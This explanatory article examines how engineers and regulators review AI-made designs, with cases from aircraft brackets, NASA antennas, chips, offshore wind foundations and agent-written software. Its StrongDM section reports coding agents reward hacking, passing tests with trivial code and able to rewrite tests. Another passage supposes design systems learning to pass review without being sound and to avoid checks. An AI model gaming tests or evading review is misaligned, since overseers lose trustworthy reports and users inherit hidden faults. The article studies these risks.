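# Human oversight of engineering design done by AI

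## How engineering designs are checked, and what changes when AI makes them

Human oversight of AI-made engineering design means that people examine the designs an AI system produces and can reject them before anyone builds or uses the result. A design may be code, a drawing or a list of dimensions, and the thing designed, called the artefact, may be a payroll program or the tail of an aircraft. Engineers have long checked one another's work, and in fields such as aviation the law requires it. Design systems are newer. These are AI systems that produce engineering designs with little human help, often faster than a person can read them, and by internal steps that even their developers can only partly follow. They already write most of the code at some companies. They are at an earlier stage in the design of aircraft, cars and industrial plants, where a mistaken approval is much harder to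 reverse.

Beyond Aero, a French company with about 80 engineers that is developing a six-seat business aircraft powered by hydrogen fuel cells, is one of the firms now handing such work to AI. In November 2026 it unveiled AeroAI, a group of AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan a task, run other software and act on the results). According to Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026), the agents run around the clock, trace what each change affects elsewhere in the aircraft, and draft analyses for engineers to review. One set of agents, Sentinel, checks every change to the 3D model, a requirement or a test result against the company's indexed records and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules that the aircraft has to meet. The target is for Sentinel to map the consequences and propose actions in under 24 hours.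 Valentin Chomel, a co-founder, puts the industry average for a medium-sized change at 17 days.

Chomel told the magazine that a named, accountable engineer reviews, approves and signs every output, and that the AI is "never validating or releasing anything by itself". Part of the tool is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. That part looks up information against certification requirements, explores flight-test data and releases documents, presumably after someone has signed them. The part that explores designs can make errors. Chomel said that if a reference point is wrong, a plus sign on one axis of a complex schematic could come out as a minus.

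This is the company's own account, and some of it describes intentions, including the 24 hours, which are a goal. The advertised cut of "more than 200%" in engineer-hours per page of certification documents cannot be right as worded, since a cut of 100% would leave no hours. Beyond Aero reports flight tests of an 85-kilowatt sub-scale prototype, but the full aircraft has not flown. Aviation Week's *Beyond Aero's Hydrogen-Electric Six-Seater Inches Toward First Flight* (2026) gives 2029 as the target. Airframer reported that the company was still applying for EASA's approval as a design organisation, with one phase complete and the next under way. AeroAI shows how one developer plans to divide the labour, but it is too early to know how well that works. GE Aerospace also reports that a generative AI app cut early design studies for a hypersonic ramjet, an engine that compresses air by its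 own forward speed, from weeks or months to a day or less.

### A bracket from requirement to service

The value of an engineer's signature depends on what the engineer has checked. Even a very simple part can show this, such as a metal bracket that bolts to an aircraft's tailplane and carries one hinge of the elevator, the moving surface that pitches the nose up or down. This example applies real rules to an invented bracket with invented numbers.

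The check begins with the hazard that, if the bracket breaks, the elevator may jam or tear loose and the pilot may lose control of pitch. The company's airworthiness office agrees with EASA which rules apply to the aircraft. For a large aeroplane, these include EASA's *CS 25.651 Proof of strength*, which requires the company to test control surfaces at limit load, the highest load it expects in service, with the fitting that connects them to the controls in place. The company must also show, by analysis or separate load tests, that the hinges meet extra strength factors. The American rule, *§ 25.651 Proof of strength* (2014) in the Code of Federal Regulations, has the same wording.

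Engineers turn the requirement into a specification, which states what the artefact must and must not do. For example, the bracket might have to carry 10 kilonewtons upward and 6 downward at limit load, and survive one and a half times those loads (15 and 9) without breaking. The company decides who signs the specification and the drawing, and names the authorised signatories in a handbook that it must give to EASA. A designer who signs the drawing vouches that the shape, dimensions and alloy are complete and ready for others to check.

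Next a stress analyst calculates the load at which the bracket would break and compares it with the load it must survive:

margin = (breaking load ÷ required load) − 1

Any margin above zero passes. If the bracket would break under an upward load of 16 kilonewtons, the margin in that direction is 16 ÷ 15 − 1, or about 0.07.

The most important signature for the bracket now comes from the compliance verification engineer. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the rules and guidance for companies that design aircraft, this engineer signs the stress report, the test programme and the test data, and must not have created the data. Britain inherited the European rules, and under the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance for light aircraft, *AMC-ELA No 3 to 21.A.239(a) Design assurance system*, the signature covers the technical content within the engineer's subject and, by implication, every supporting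 document. An engineer who signs the bracket's stress report has therefore also approved the load calculation that it cites on page three.

A rig then pulls on a physical bracket. The company has to assure EASA that the test specimen matches the design, because a good result on a slightly thicker bracket would be little evidence that the design is strong enough.

All of this is verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification, and the artefact built to it, serve the real need. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on products that contain machine learning, makes the same distinction. Suppose a gust from behind can load the hinge of a parked aircraft to 17 kilonewtons, but nobody considered parked aircraft when writing the specification. The bracket would pass verification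 but break in such a gust.

Chomel's sign error is a good test of the whole chain of checks. If a design system swaps up and down, it makes the bracket strong in the wrong direction, so that it would break at 16 kilonewtons downward but at only 9.5 upward. With the directions swapped, both calculated margins are positive (0.07 and 0.06) and the arithmetic is correct. A verification engineer who checks the arithmetic will sign off on the design unless they also check the direction of the air load against the specification. On the rig, a true upward pull breaks the bracket before it reaches the limit load of 10 kilonewtons. But if the test team took its load directions from the same faulty model, the bracket passes.

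Certification, the formal approval of a design by a regulator or other authorised body, depends on these papers. The airworthiness office checks that the compliance documents are complete and signs them for release. The head of the design organisation then signs a declaration of compliance for the aircraft. Under the British text of the rule, in CAA's *Demonstration of compliance with the type certification basis*, the applicant declares that it has demonstrated compliance and has identified no feature that may make the product unsafe. But EASA reads the head's signature as confirming that the company followed the procedures in its handbook. The most senior person to sign therefore vouches mainly for a process, while the people who know the bracket itself are the more junior analyst and verification engineer.

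After certification, a factory inspector confirms that each bracket conforms to the design data and is in a condition for safe operation, as the CAA defines the task. For critical parts, a second person may have to inspect independently. The inspector assumes the drawing is correct. Once the aircraft is in service, *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013) requires the holder of the type certificate to report to the agency any failure or defect it knows of that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. This duty would reveal the parked-aircraft problem, but late and perhaps after it had done some harm.

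Human review means that a person with the power to reject a design examines it, so not every signature on the list counts. The verification engineer is supposed to do this for the bracket. If that engineer signs forty reports in a morning without opening them, the review is nominal and would not have stopped a bad design.

### What AI does to the chain

Much of this applies to an AI design system without any change of wording, which is part of the difficulty. EASA's test of independence is that the verifier did not create the data. When a person writes the stress report, both the writer and the verifier end up knowing the bracket, and EASA's guidance allows them to work together, so the verifier can ask the writer why a load case looks odd. When an AI system writes the report, every engineer in the building passes the test, but there may be no second person who has worked through the problem,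 which the rule used to guarantee.

AI also changes the amount of design work to be checked. EASA normally expects one nominated verification engineer for each subject on a product. It also requires companies to have enough experienced staff, and they must get its approval before substantially reducing the number or experience of those staff. A sudden rise in the number of designs per engineer is not listed among the changes that need prior approval, though the general duty to have enough staff ought to cover it. Such a rise could exceed review capacity, the amount of design work that qualified people can examine properly in a given time. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for aerospace* (2026) argues that commercial success will depend on how reliably organisations can validate, produce and support a design, as well as on what they can design.

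Companies can respond by involving people less directly in each design. Beyond Aero describes a process in which an engineer examines and approves each bracket design before it goes forward.

An engineer who supervises a design process checks the method and a sample of the results instead of every design. Suppose a design system sizes 400 brackets, and an engineer approves the method, examines 20 brackets chosen at random and accepts the rest. If one bracket is bad, the chance that it is among the 20 is 5%. If the swapped sign has spoiled half of them, the chance that the sample misses every bad one is less than one in a million, although the engineer still has to recognise the fault on seeing it. Sampling is therefore good at catching repeated faults but likely to miss a single bad part, which can be enough to bring down an aircraft. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a plan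 to work on AI that performs tasks autonomously under human supervision, which points towards this arrangement. Regulators already treat companies in a similar way. EASA can let an approved organisation sign off certain major changes without EASA's involvement, provided that the work closely resembles earlier approved projects, repeats the same certification process and comes from an organisation with a good enough record.

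A company can also call in an engineer only when an alarm goes off. For example, software could release every bracket with a calculated margin above 0.05 and call an engineer for the others. An alarm covers only the faults that somebody thought to measure. The bracket with the swapped sign has margins of 0.07 and 0.06, so the software would release it without calling an engineer.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these, which hides a good deal. And even approval of each design can decay into nominal review. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, count over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the risks for their profession. They hold that AI is no substitute for engineering judgement. Their open question is under what conditions engineers can use it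 in ways they can verify. (Regulators have a partial answer for conventional software in tool qualification, the evidence they ask for before a tool's output may go unchecked.)

### Two kinds of opacity

People who complain that nobody understands AI-made designs may mean that nobody understands the system that made the design, or that nobody understands the design itself. The bracket shows how one can be true without the other.

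An opaque AI system can produce a design that engineers understand. Suppose a large neural network proposes a plain bracket with a solid arm 30 millimetres wide and 40 deep, and the load acts 80 millimetres from the arm's root. No one can say why the network produced those dimensions, but that hardly matters for checking the arm's strength. A load of 15 kilonewtons gives a bending moment of 1,200 newton-metres. Dividing this by the arm's section modulus (its resistance to bending) of 8,000 cubic millimetres gives a stress of 150 megapascals. Strong aircraft aluminium alloys break at about three times that stress or more. The bolts and the hinge need separate calculations, but a stress engineer could finish them in an afternoon and would then understand the bracket as well as if a colleague had drawn it.

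The bracket could instead come from topology optimisation, a technique much older than today's language models. The program divides the permitted space into small cells, calculates how much each cell contributes to stiffness under the specified loads, thins out the cells that contribute little, and repeats until it reaches the weight target. An engineer can read every line of the program and run it again to get the same shape. But the shape may be a web of forty curved struts, like the inside of a bone. Nobody can say what a given strut is for, except that the bracket is less stiff without it, or what happens if a mechanic nicks it with a spanner. An engineer can therefore understand the system without understanding the design it produces. Similarly, programmers understand parser generators, which turn the grammar of a language into code that reads it, but almost nobody reads the tables that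 those programs produce.

The two kinds of opacity need different remedies. Research into the inner workings of neural networks might one day explain why the network preferred 40 millimetres to 35, but it would not make the design with forty struts easier to understand. Determinism, which Chomel mentions as a feature of part of AeroAI, also concerns only the system. Opacity of the design probably does most harm in validation. A computer can check forty struts against every load in the specification, but noticing a missing load, such as the gust on a parked aircraft, seems to require someone who can look at the part and see how it might fail. Opacity of the system matters more when people are worried about the next design or what the system was optimising for.

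### Where people disagree

Suppose the bone-like bracket has passed every test anyone has devised. Some people would fly it, whether a person or an AI designed it. Others think an accountable engineer must be able to explain why it is strong enough, because tests cover only the cases people think of. They disagree about whether anyone can judge a design without understanding it, and the answer may differ for a bracket and a flight-control program.

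A more practical dispute is about how much careful reading will continue as the pace increases. If agents deliver in a day what used to take 17, the verification engineer must read faster, read less or become the bottleneck. One option is to automate the checking, either with a second AI system as reviewer or with formal proof, a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that the design, as modelled, has a stated property. Critics object that such a proof covers only the model, so a proof built on the swapped axis would still succeed.

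We have so far assumed that the swapped sign was an honest mistake. But if developers train a design system to get its designs approved, it could learn to produce designs that pass review without being sound. The most contested questions are whether such a system would start to avoid being checked, and whether anything like this has already happened.

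## The view that a design should be judged by tests, whoever made it

If an engineer with thirty years of experience and an AI system produced identical drawings of the tailplane bracket, brackets made from them would break at the same load, and no test could tell them apart. People who want designs to be judged by tests conclude that a rule that accepts the engineer's drawing and rejects the AI's cannot be based on the bracket itself.

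Supporters of this view can add that engineers often understand their own work less well than the objection assumes. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, makers of wireless chips refine each new design by trial and error, partly because it is often too complex for anyone to understand fully. They also stay close to templates that worked before. Explanations are also weaker evidence than they seem. A language model can write a fluent justification for a bad bracket as easily as for a good one, and a reviewer who has just read it may check the test rig less carefully.

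Critics usually reply that tests never cover everything, and that a reviewer can infer something about what they miss from the design's origin. An experienced engineer's bracket probably has no absurd weakness in an untested direction, because that engineer has seen brackets fail. Nobody has similar grounds for trusting a new design system. Defenders of testing can accept this and still argue that the remedy is wider tests and a track record, which a machine can build as a person does. Checking for rare failures requires a very large number of tests, but some machine-made designs have already advanced far on test results alone.

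### Antennas and chips of unfamiliar shape

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Each carried an antenna made of a single wire, bent at odd angles into a shape that an antenna engineer would be unlikely to draw. The shape came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates random candidates, scores them, keeps the best, and varies and combines those to make new ones.

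Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who designed the antenna, encoded each candidate as a set of building instructions, such as "extend the wire by this length" or "turn by this angle". A simulator then calculated the antenna's gain (how strongly it sends and receives) in several hundred directions, five degrees apart. It also calculated the voltage standing wave ratio, which rises as the antenna reflects more power back towards the radio instead of radiating it. In the first version of the program, the score was

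F = standing wave ratio term × gain error × number of directions with too little gain (scaled)

and the program looked for the lowest F. Jason Lohn, one of the NASA scientists, told SpaceNews that "we told the computer program what performance the antenna should have". The first design took about ten hours of computing.

A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, and the team compared it with the evolved one on a mock-up of the spacecraft, which needs one antenna on top and one underneath. Two conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each reached 80%, and two evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, against about five for the conventional one. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, that the evolved antenna met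 the requirements, and nobody had to explain why its wire bent where it did.

The project also shows where people's understanding was still needed. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* recounts that the team had built the best antenna from each of two evolutionary programs, and both were in flight-qualification testing when NASA changed the requirements. The satellites would now fly in a much lower orbit, and the antenna also had to work straight overhead. The leading design had four identical arms, and this symmetry guaranteed a dead spot in that direction. Further evolution could not have fixed this, because the program searched only four-armed shapes. The engineers recognised the problem, set the program to search single-armed shapes instead, and had a new prototype within a month. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough.

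An antenna is a favourable case for the tests-only view. Its specification is a short list of numbers, simulators predict its behaviour well, and engineers can use a test chamber to measure nearly everything it will have to do. Engineers could also read every line of the program, unlike a modern neural network, so only the design was opaque, as with the bone-like bracket.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs wireless chips with deep-learning models, and both the models and the designs are hard to understand. The models start from the performance the designer wants and work back to a layout, treating the chip as one object instead of assembling it from known parts. The group manufactured some of the designs, and Live Science reported that they performed better than existing ones. Electronics For You more cautiously wrote that the fabricated circuits matched, and in some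 cases beat, those of experienced engineers. In *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Toohey (June 2026) relayed Sengupta's account of newer work, in which a model produces a structure ready for fabrication in about six minutes.

Many of the layouts in the original study did not work at all, and Sengupta said that human designers still had to correct the system's mistakes. Someone who judges designs by tests can accept a generator that often fails, as long as the checks are good and a failure wastes only a simulation or a sample. But this leaves no other safeguard against a fault that the checks miss.

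Engineers may not always have to choose between performance and a design they can follow. *AI-Enabled End-to-End Design in RFICs with Controllable Architectural Style* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for designing amplifiers whose style the user can set anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". A company could use such a control to see how much performance, if any, it gives up by asking for a circuit that its engineers recognise. Systems built on language models may tend to produce familiar designs anyway. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 use the chip industry's standard design software to design a radio transmitter for frequencies around 245 gigahertz. The agent worked semi-autonomously, and the circuit consists of blocks with textbook names, including a Colpitts oscillator and a frequency doubler. Its performance figures come from simulation, and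 it has not yet been put through the kind of test that the Princeton chips passed.

Commercial chipmakers already rely on automated layout. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that customers of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, have used its AI optimisation tool, with a lot of human guidance, on more than 100 designs sent to manufacture.

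### A floating foundation that passed an outside review

A foundation for a large floating wind turbine contains thousands of tonnes of steel and has to survive storms for 25 years, so a mistake costs far more than a spoiled chip. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Engineer, a design system from a group at Zhejiang University and two Chinese energy companies. The system designed a foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine. The China Classification Society (CCS), which writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them, gave the concept its approval in principle.

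The process starts with a language model, which reads the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the society's rules, and turns them into a structured specification. From then on it mostly runs conventional engineering programs. A topology optimiser, like the one behind the bone-like bracket but able to put material back as well as remove it, works out the basic layout with a structural solver called CalculiX. The system then scales the layout up to the required power by making it wider but no deeper. The first guess for the width is

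new width = old width × √(new power ÷ old power)

so a turbine with four times the power starts with a foundation twice as wide. The system adjusts this figure to use as little steel as it can without letting the platform tilt by more than five degrees under the turbine's thrust.

Next, another optimiser varies the diameter and wall thickness of the steel tubes for up to 100 rounds to find the lightest version that stays within limits on tilt, strength, fatigue and resonance with the turning rotor. A simulation called Zwind calculates the combined loads on the structure from the wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls, both in normal operation and in extreme seas. The system also produces drawings and a design report.

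If the geometry breaks down, a solver stops or a result exceeds a limit, the system chooses a correction from a predefined set and runs the phase again, which makes the process a loop. It may rebuild the mesh, loosen the solver's tolerance, change some dimensions or go back to an earlier layout. The language model can call only approved tools, and the software checks the format of every input. The model therefore cannot get a design accepted by describing it well if the calculations show an overload. Yu and colleagues call this a "verification-closed" regime, and it is close to a working implementation of the tests-only view.

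When a candidate has passed these calculations, an internal automated reviewer decides whether it is good enough to stop. It gives marks out of 100 for five qualities and combines them:

score = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

The search ends when a candidate scores at least 85 and has no single mark below 60. The team calibrated the marks on 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 megawatts. Scoring takes two to five minutes and needs no new simulation, so the system can screen thousands of candidates.

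To check the reviewer, the team separately scored the same projects against published classification rules. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation between the orders. This is respectable, but the comparison is small, and the team ran both the reviewer and the rules-based scoring. If the figure rests on 11 pairs of scores, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9. The paper also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11 projects (ten would be 91%). Perhaps the team counted each project's five marks separately, since 49 of 55 is 89%.

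The score also probably does not measure what a regulator looks for. Steel use and cost carry 55% of the weight, and a thinner structure scores better on both. The formula leaves out strength and stability because the solvers are supposed to have dealt with them. The threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so most approved projects score below it. The reviewer seems more useful for picking the most economical of the candidates that passed the calculations than for telling safe designs from unsafe ones.

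The system's best candidate scored 91. It needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, against 278 for TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers worked on for two years. That saves 8.1% of the steel, or about 450 tonnes for the whole foundation, and the estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower. In the simulations, the platform moved about as much as TuQiang or less in extreme seas, and strength and fatigue stayed within their limits.

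The comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it should. TuQiang was one of the 11 projects used to calibrate the reviewer, and its chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the paper's authors, so the newer design could draw on lessons from the older one. The newer design is also only a concept, and structures often gain weight when engineers work out the welds and fittings. Even so, an 8% saving in steel is large when specialists had already optimised the older design.

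The team then sent only its best candidate to CCS, whose expert panel asked three rounds of formal questions. The first round covered the reasoning behind the overall design and its basic stability, the second covered strength and fatigue, and the third covered the moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design. The system had logged every step, so the engineers could trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed result and reply faster. CCS approved the design after closing every item.

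The most encouraging evidence for the tests-only view is that an outside body, CCS, examined a largely machine-made design for a heavy structure and found it sound enough to develop further. This is better evidence than any score the team could give its own design. But Yu and colleagues also call the internal reviewer a "faithful predictor" of regulators' judgement, which one success cannot show. The team would also have to submit designs with low scores and see whether they failed. In addition, the design that CCS approved had changed slightly since it scored 91.

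The panel's questions do not fit the view perfectly either, because the panel began by asking for the design's rationale, which somebody had to supply. Two leaders of the TuQiang project, who knew a great deal about floating foundations, were among the people available to do this. A company without such people might have found the same questions much harder to answer, even with the same design and logs.

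Approval in principle covers feasibility at the concept stage. Detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final approval come later, and Yu and colleagues leave detailed design and construction entirely to human engineers. They acknowledge that their simulations cannot determine the effects of breaking waves and slamming, which need tests in a wave basin or a very large amount of computation, and that a full-scale prototype is needed to support any claim that a design can survive typhoons. They also want the engineer who submits a design to stay accountable for it, and AI authorship to be disclosed to the classification society, so even they think a design's origin matters for some purposes.

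### Software that nobody has to read

Some programmers have gone further and stopped reading the designs. StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, set up a three-person team in July 2025 to develop programs this way. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by the company's co-founder and chief technology officer (McCarthy, 2026), sets two rules, which forbid people to write the code or to review it. People write specifications and descriptions of what users need to do, and AI agents write and test code until the results are good enough.

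The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrowly written test without doing any work, and the agents took shortcuts of this kind. An agent could also rewrite a test stored in the same folder as the code. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for satisfying a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

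StrongDM's answer was to replace many of the tests with scenarios, often stored where the coding agents cannot see them. A scenario describes a task from start to finish as a user would experience it. For example, a new employee might join the finance team, ask for access to a spreadsheet and receive it, then lose it on moving to another department. Since some of the products themselves contain language models, and so may behave differently from one run to the next, the team measures success as a proportion:

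satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

A language model often does the judging. The scenarios serve the same purpose as the held-out data researchers use to test a trained model, because an agent cannot tailor its code to scenarios it has not seen.

Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real outside services would exceed their usage limits and might look like an attack. StrongDM's AI team therefore had agents build working replicas of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The team can also use the replicas to test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the live services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. They checked the replicas with popular software libraries written for the real services,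 aiming for those libraries to work without changes.

That check matters because if one agent misreads Okta's documentation when it builds the replica, and another misreads it in the same way when it writes the product, every scenario will pass but the product will fail on the real Okta. The bracket had the same problem when the test rig took its load directions from the faulty model. Libraries from outside the factory give the team an independent comparison, at least for the functions that the libraries use.

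Willison, an independent programmer, visited the team in October 2025 and saw the replicas and many simulated users at work. He compares the hidden scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team, which he considers expensive but very effective. He also remarks that security software is the last thing one would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. Security is a particular worry because satisfaction measures how often legitimate users get the right result. Letting an intruder in as well does not lower that figure unless someone has written a scenario about intruders.

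The demonstrations show that three people could build elaborate working software this way within three months. The software's quality is much less clear. McCarthy reports no defect rate, no satisfaction score and no comparison with similar code that people had reviewed. The team has published one of its programs, which has about 32,000 lines of code and stores AI conversation histories. Outsiders can inspect this code, which the team itself did not read. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room to improve, and Willison doubts that many businesses could justify about $20,000 a month.

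OpenAI has tried a milder version on a larger program. In late August 2025, a team that grew from three engineers to seven started with an empty repository and had the company's coding agent, Codex, write everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the product had about a million lines of code after five months, and the team estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. Engineers may review a change but do not have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, and revises until all the reviewing agents approve.

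The team soon ran short of human attention, especially for checking that the product worked, so it gave Codex the means to run the application, read its logs, reproduce a reported bug, and record videos of the failure and the repair. Automatic rules enforce the structure of the code. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", until it wrote its standards as rules and set agents to look for violations in the background.

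Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, some of them daily, and it also has outside testers, which is real evidence that it works well enough to be useful. But Lopopolo gives no count of defects or failures. In *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo's account, Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds that the measures Lopopolo describes mostly protect the internal quality of the code, and that the account lacks verification of what the program does. This is a little harsh, since an agent that operates the application and films the result is checking behaviour. But the same agent wrote the code, and Lopopolo mentions no hidden scenarios like StrongDM's, so it is difficult to tell how much those checks catch.

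Lopopolo defends the light checking on the grounds that, when agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal product whose users can report a bug and get a fix the next day. It does not apply to the wind-turbine foundation, where a correction after installation might mean towing the structure back to port, or to the aircraft bracket, where a correction may come after an accident. The legal position of a company that ships unreviewed code is a separate question.

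Lopopolo also says that nobody yet knows how well the structure of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years. Testing the finished product is a poor way to find out, because tests show only what the program does today. Its future also depends on how easy it is to change, and if no person has ever learned how it works, an agent may be the one changing it.

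## The view that a responsible person must understand the design

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early case for human understanding in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His central claim was that people can lose control of a machine even if they could understand everything it does given enough time.

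Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he warned that they may do so only after it has finished its task, when criticism is no longer of any use. He was answering the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so its makers can always step in. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen.

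Wiener argued that slow understanding can do harm even if somebody can switch the machine off, because a person who does not know what the machine is doing will not know when to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have perfectly good muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

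He concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. If a machine's action is too fast and irreversible for people to interfere efficiently, they had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

This applies less directly to design than to a machine in operation. A drawing of a bracket does nothing until someone builds the bracket, so the engineer who has to sign it can take as long as the company allows. But the danger depends on speed and irreversibility occurring together, and a company combines them if it lets the pace of its design system decide how long an engineer may spend on an aircraft part. Some artefacts also operate fast themselves. Reviewers who don't understand a flight-control program before its release will not be able to follow what it does in flight.

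### Why understanding and testing might both be necessary

Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, apply the argument to modern engineering in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*. They write about machines and devices, but not pure software. They assume that AI systems will one day do most of the design work on their own, propose eight principles for that situation, and call for continuing debate about good practice.

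The first two principles are that people control the overall process and are accountable for supervising it. The next two require designs to be explainable and tested. Engineers should also define each task narrowly, check that the design complies, and sandbox the AI systems, which means restricting what each one may do and what information passes between them. The last two principles are that the systems should fit human intentions and ask when in doubt, and that people should judge a product in its whole context.

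The most important principle here is explainable design, which requires results to be "sufficiently understandable for the responsible actors to enable them to assess safety". Göpfert and colleagues reason that people who understand a product well enough can trust their own understanding and need not trust the black box that produced it. Accountability alone is therefore not enough. Supervisors who are not held accountable may neglect their duty in order to save money, but even willing supervisors cannot do their duty if the design is not explainable.

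The principle requires the responsible person to understand the designed object. Its proponents think a transparent design process helps but is not necessary for judging safety. They would therefore accept a plain bracket designed by an inscrutable neural network, but would have doubts about a web of forty struts designed by a fully readable program.

They also require tests because theoretical understanding is "error-prone and rarely complete". An engineer may believe that a bracket will bend before it cracks, and a test can show that it cracks first. Understanding also improves the tests. If the engineer sees that a crack is likely to start at a sharp corner, the team can load that corner thousands of times instead of pulling once on the whole part.

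Göpfert and colleagues add that if AI reduces people's understanding of technology over the long run, testing will have to become more important to compensate. This concedes a good deal to people who would judge designs by tests alone, though Göpfert and colleagues do not say how much lost understanding testing can make up for. Their paper is a perspective with no experiments, and they describe its considerations as theoretical.

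According to *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper by chip designers, people who review a human engineer's circuit can trace its rationale, compare it with known layouts and draw on years of experience. These methods stop working if developers reward an AI agent only for circuits that work and perform well, because nothing then keeps the agent to patterns that people recognise. The same freedom lets it find circuits that no engineer would have conceived, and insisting on familiar designs would rule those out. Göpfert and colleagues recommend examining unfamiliar designs more closely, especially features that serve no stated objective, since these may have a harmful second function. By that advice, NASA's bent-wire antenna would have deserved extra scrutiny, though it would probably have passed.

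### What a specification leaves out

Wiener's fallback was to be sure of the purpose, and a design system's purpose is whatever its specification states. People tend to leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention, which Göpfert and colleagues call latent requirements. Human designers supply many of these from common sense, often without noticing, but a design system may not supply them. One that optimises hard is likely to exploit the omission, because it isn't penalised for breaking an unwritten requirement.

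Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a rain jacket that must keep water out, let sweat escape, weigh under 300 grams and survive fifty washes. A coating made with toxic "forever chemicals" might do best on every requirement. The jacket would then pass every test based on the specification, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. A person who knows what the coating is made of can object that it harms people and rivers, even though nobody listed either as a concern. Writing better constraints reduces the risk, but Göpfert and colleagues do not think it can replace this kind of judgement, because constraints "tend to be incomplete". The gust that catches the parked aircraft is another example of a missing requirement.

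The jacket example supports human designers less than it seems to. Clothing companies used fluorinated coatings for decades, and their chemists knew what was in them. Understanding the design did not help while the people involved were unaware of the harm or did not much mind it. It is also unclear that only a person could raise the objection. A current language model asked to criticise the jacket would very probably mention the coating, since so much has been written about these chemicals. The argument is stronger for requirements that nobody has recorded, such as where the mechanics in a particular hangar like to lean their ladders. It supports having the design examined by someone with broad knowledge of its surroundings. Showing that this person must be the one who signs for it would take a further argument, about responsibility or about what happens after approval.

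### Understanding a program well enough to repair it

In software, the argument about what happens after approval is mostly about repairs. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, starts from the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that the essential part of a program is a theory in its programmers' heads. This theory, which the code alone does not contain, lets them explain the program, change it and find out why it has failed. Ginac uses "epistemological debt" to mean the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. It becomes a problem for the organisation when something breaks and nobody on hand can reason about the cause.

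In one of his examples, an engineer wrote the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, and AI-generated changes rework it over six months. She reviews and approves each change, and every test passes. Then customers start to see duplicate charges. She first looks at the check she designed to prevent duplicates, which recognises a repeated payment by its key, and finds it working. But one of the changes moved where the program creates the key, so every retry now gets a new key and is treated as a new payment. Her theory, which was correct for the system she built, no longer fits the one that is running.

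If Ginac is right, approving a change does not give a reviewer the understanding that comes from working it out, and even with careful human review, a company could end up with nobody who understands its software. His story is invented, and he has not run a study. But he does make a testable prediction that, among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI should take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, even if they have no more defects. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) makes a related point, that programmers form a partial picture of their code as they write it, even when the code is messy. It also acknowledges that the problem is old, since programmers have long copied solutions from websites without understanding them.

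Physical artefacts raise the same issue after certification. If an inspector finds a crack in one of the bracket's forty struts, someone may have to decide by morning whether the aircraft can fly.

### Responsible charge

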